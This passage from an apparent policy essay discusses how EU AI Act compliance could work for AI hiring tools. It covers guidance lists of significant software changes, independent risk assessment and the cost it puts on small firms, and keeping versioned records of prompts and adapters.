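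Clear lists of examples would also help firms without lawyers. EU guidance on medical devices gives examples of significant and non-significant software changes and a flowchart, and Schnurr recommends drawing on it for the AI Act. The entries would have to describe the effects of a change, because a list that called prompt edits minor and fine-tuning major would bring back the avoidance problem. Schnurr also warns that any numerical shortcuts should not favour one technology over another.

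Yew and colleagues would go further and consider having independent assessors carry out the risk assessments, because companies that assess themselves can choose tests that make them look good. That seems reasonable for a bank that screens 100,000 applicants a year, but for a firm with a small personnel department, the fee could exceed the value of the tool. The firm might then go back to having recruiters read the CVs, along with any prejudices that influenced the 500 decisions.

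An easier safeguard is to require the firm to save every version of its standing prompt and any adapter, along with the date, the name of the underlying model and the test results. This takes a few minutes per change and a little storage. If a rejected applicant complained, an authority could then rerun the test on the version that had ranked them, provided the host still offered the model. A firm that had swapped prompts after testing would have to falsify its records to hide the change.
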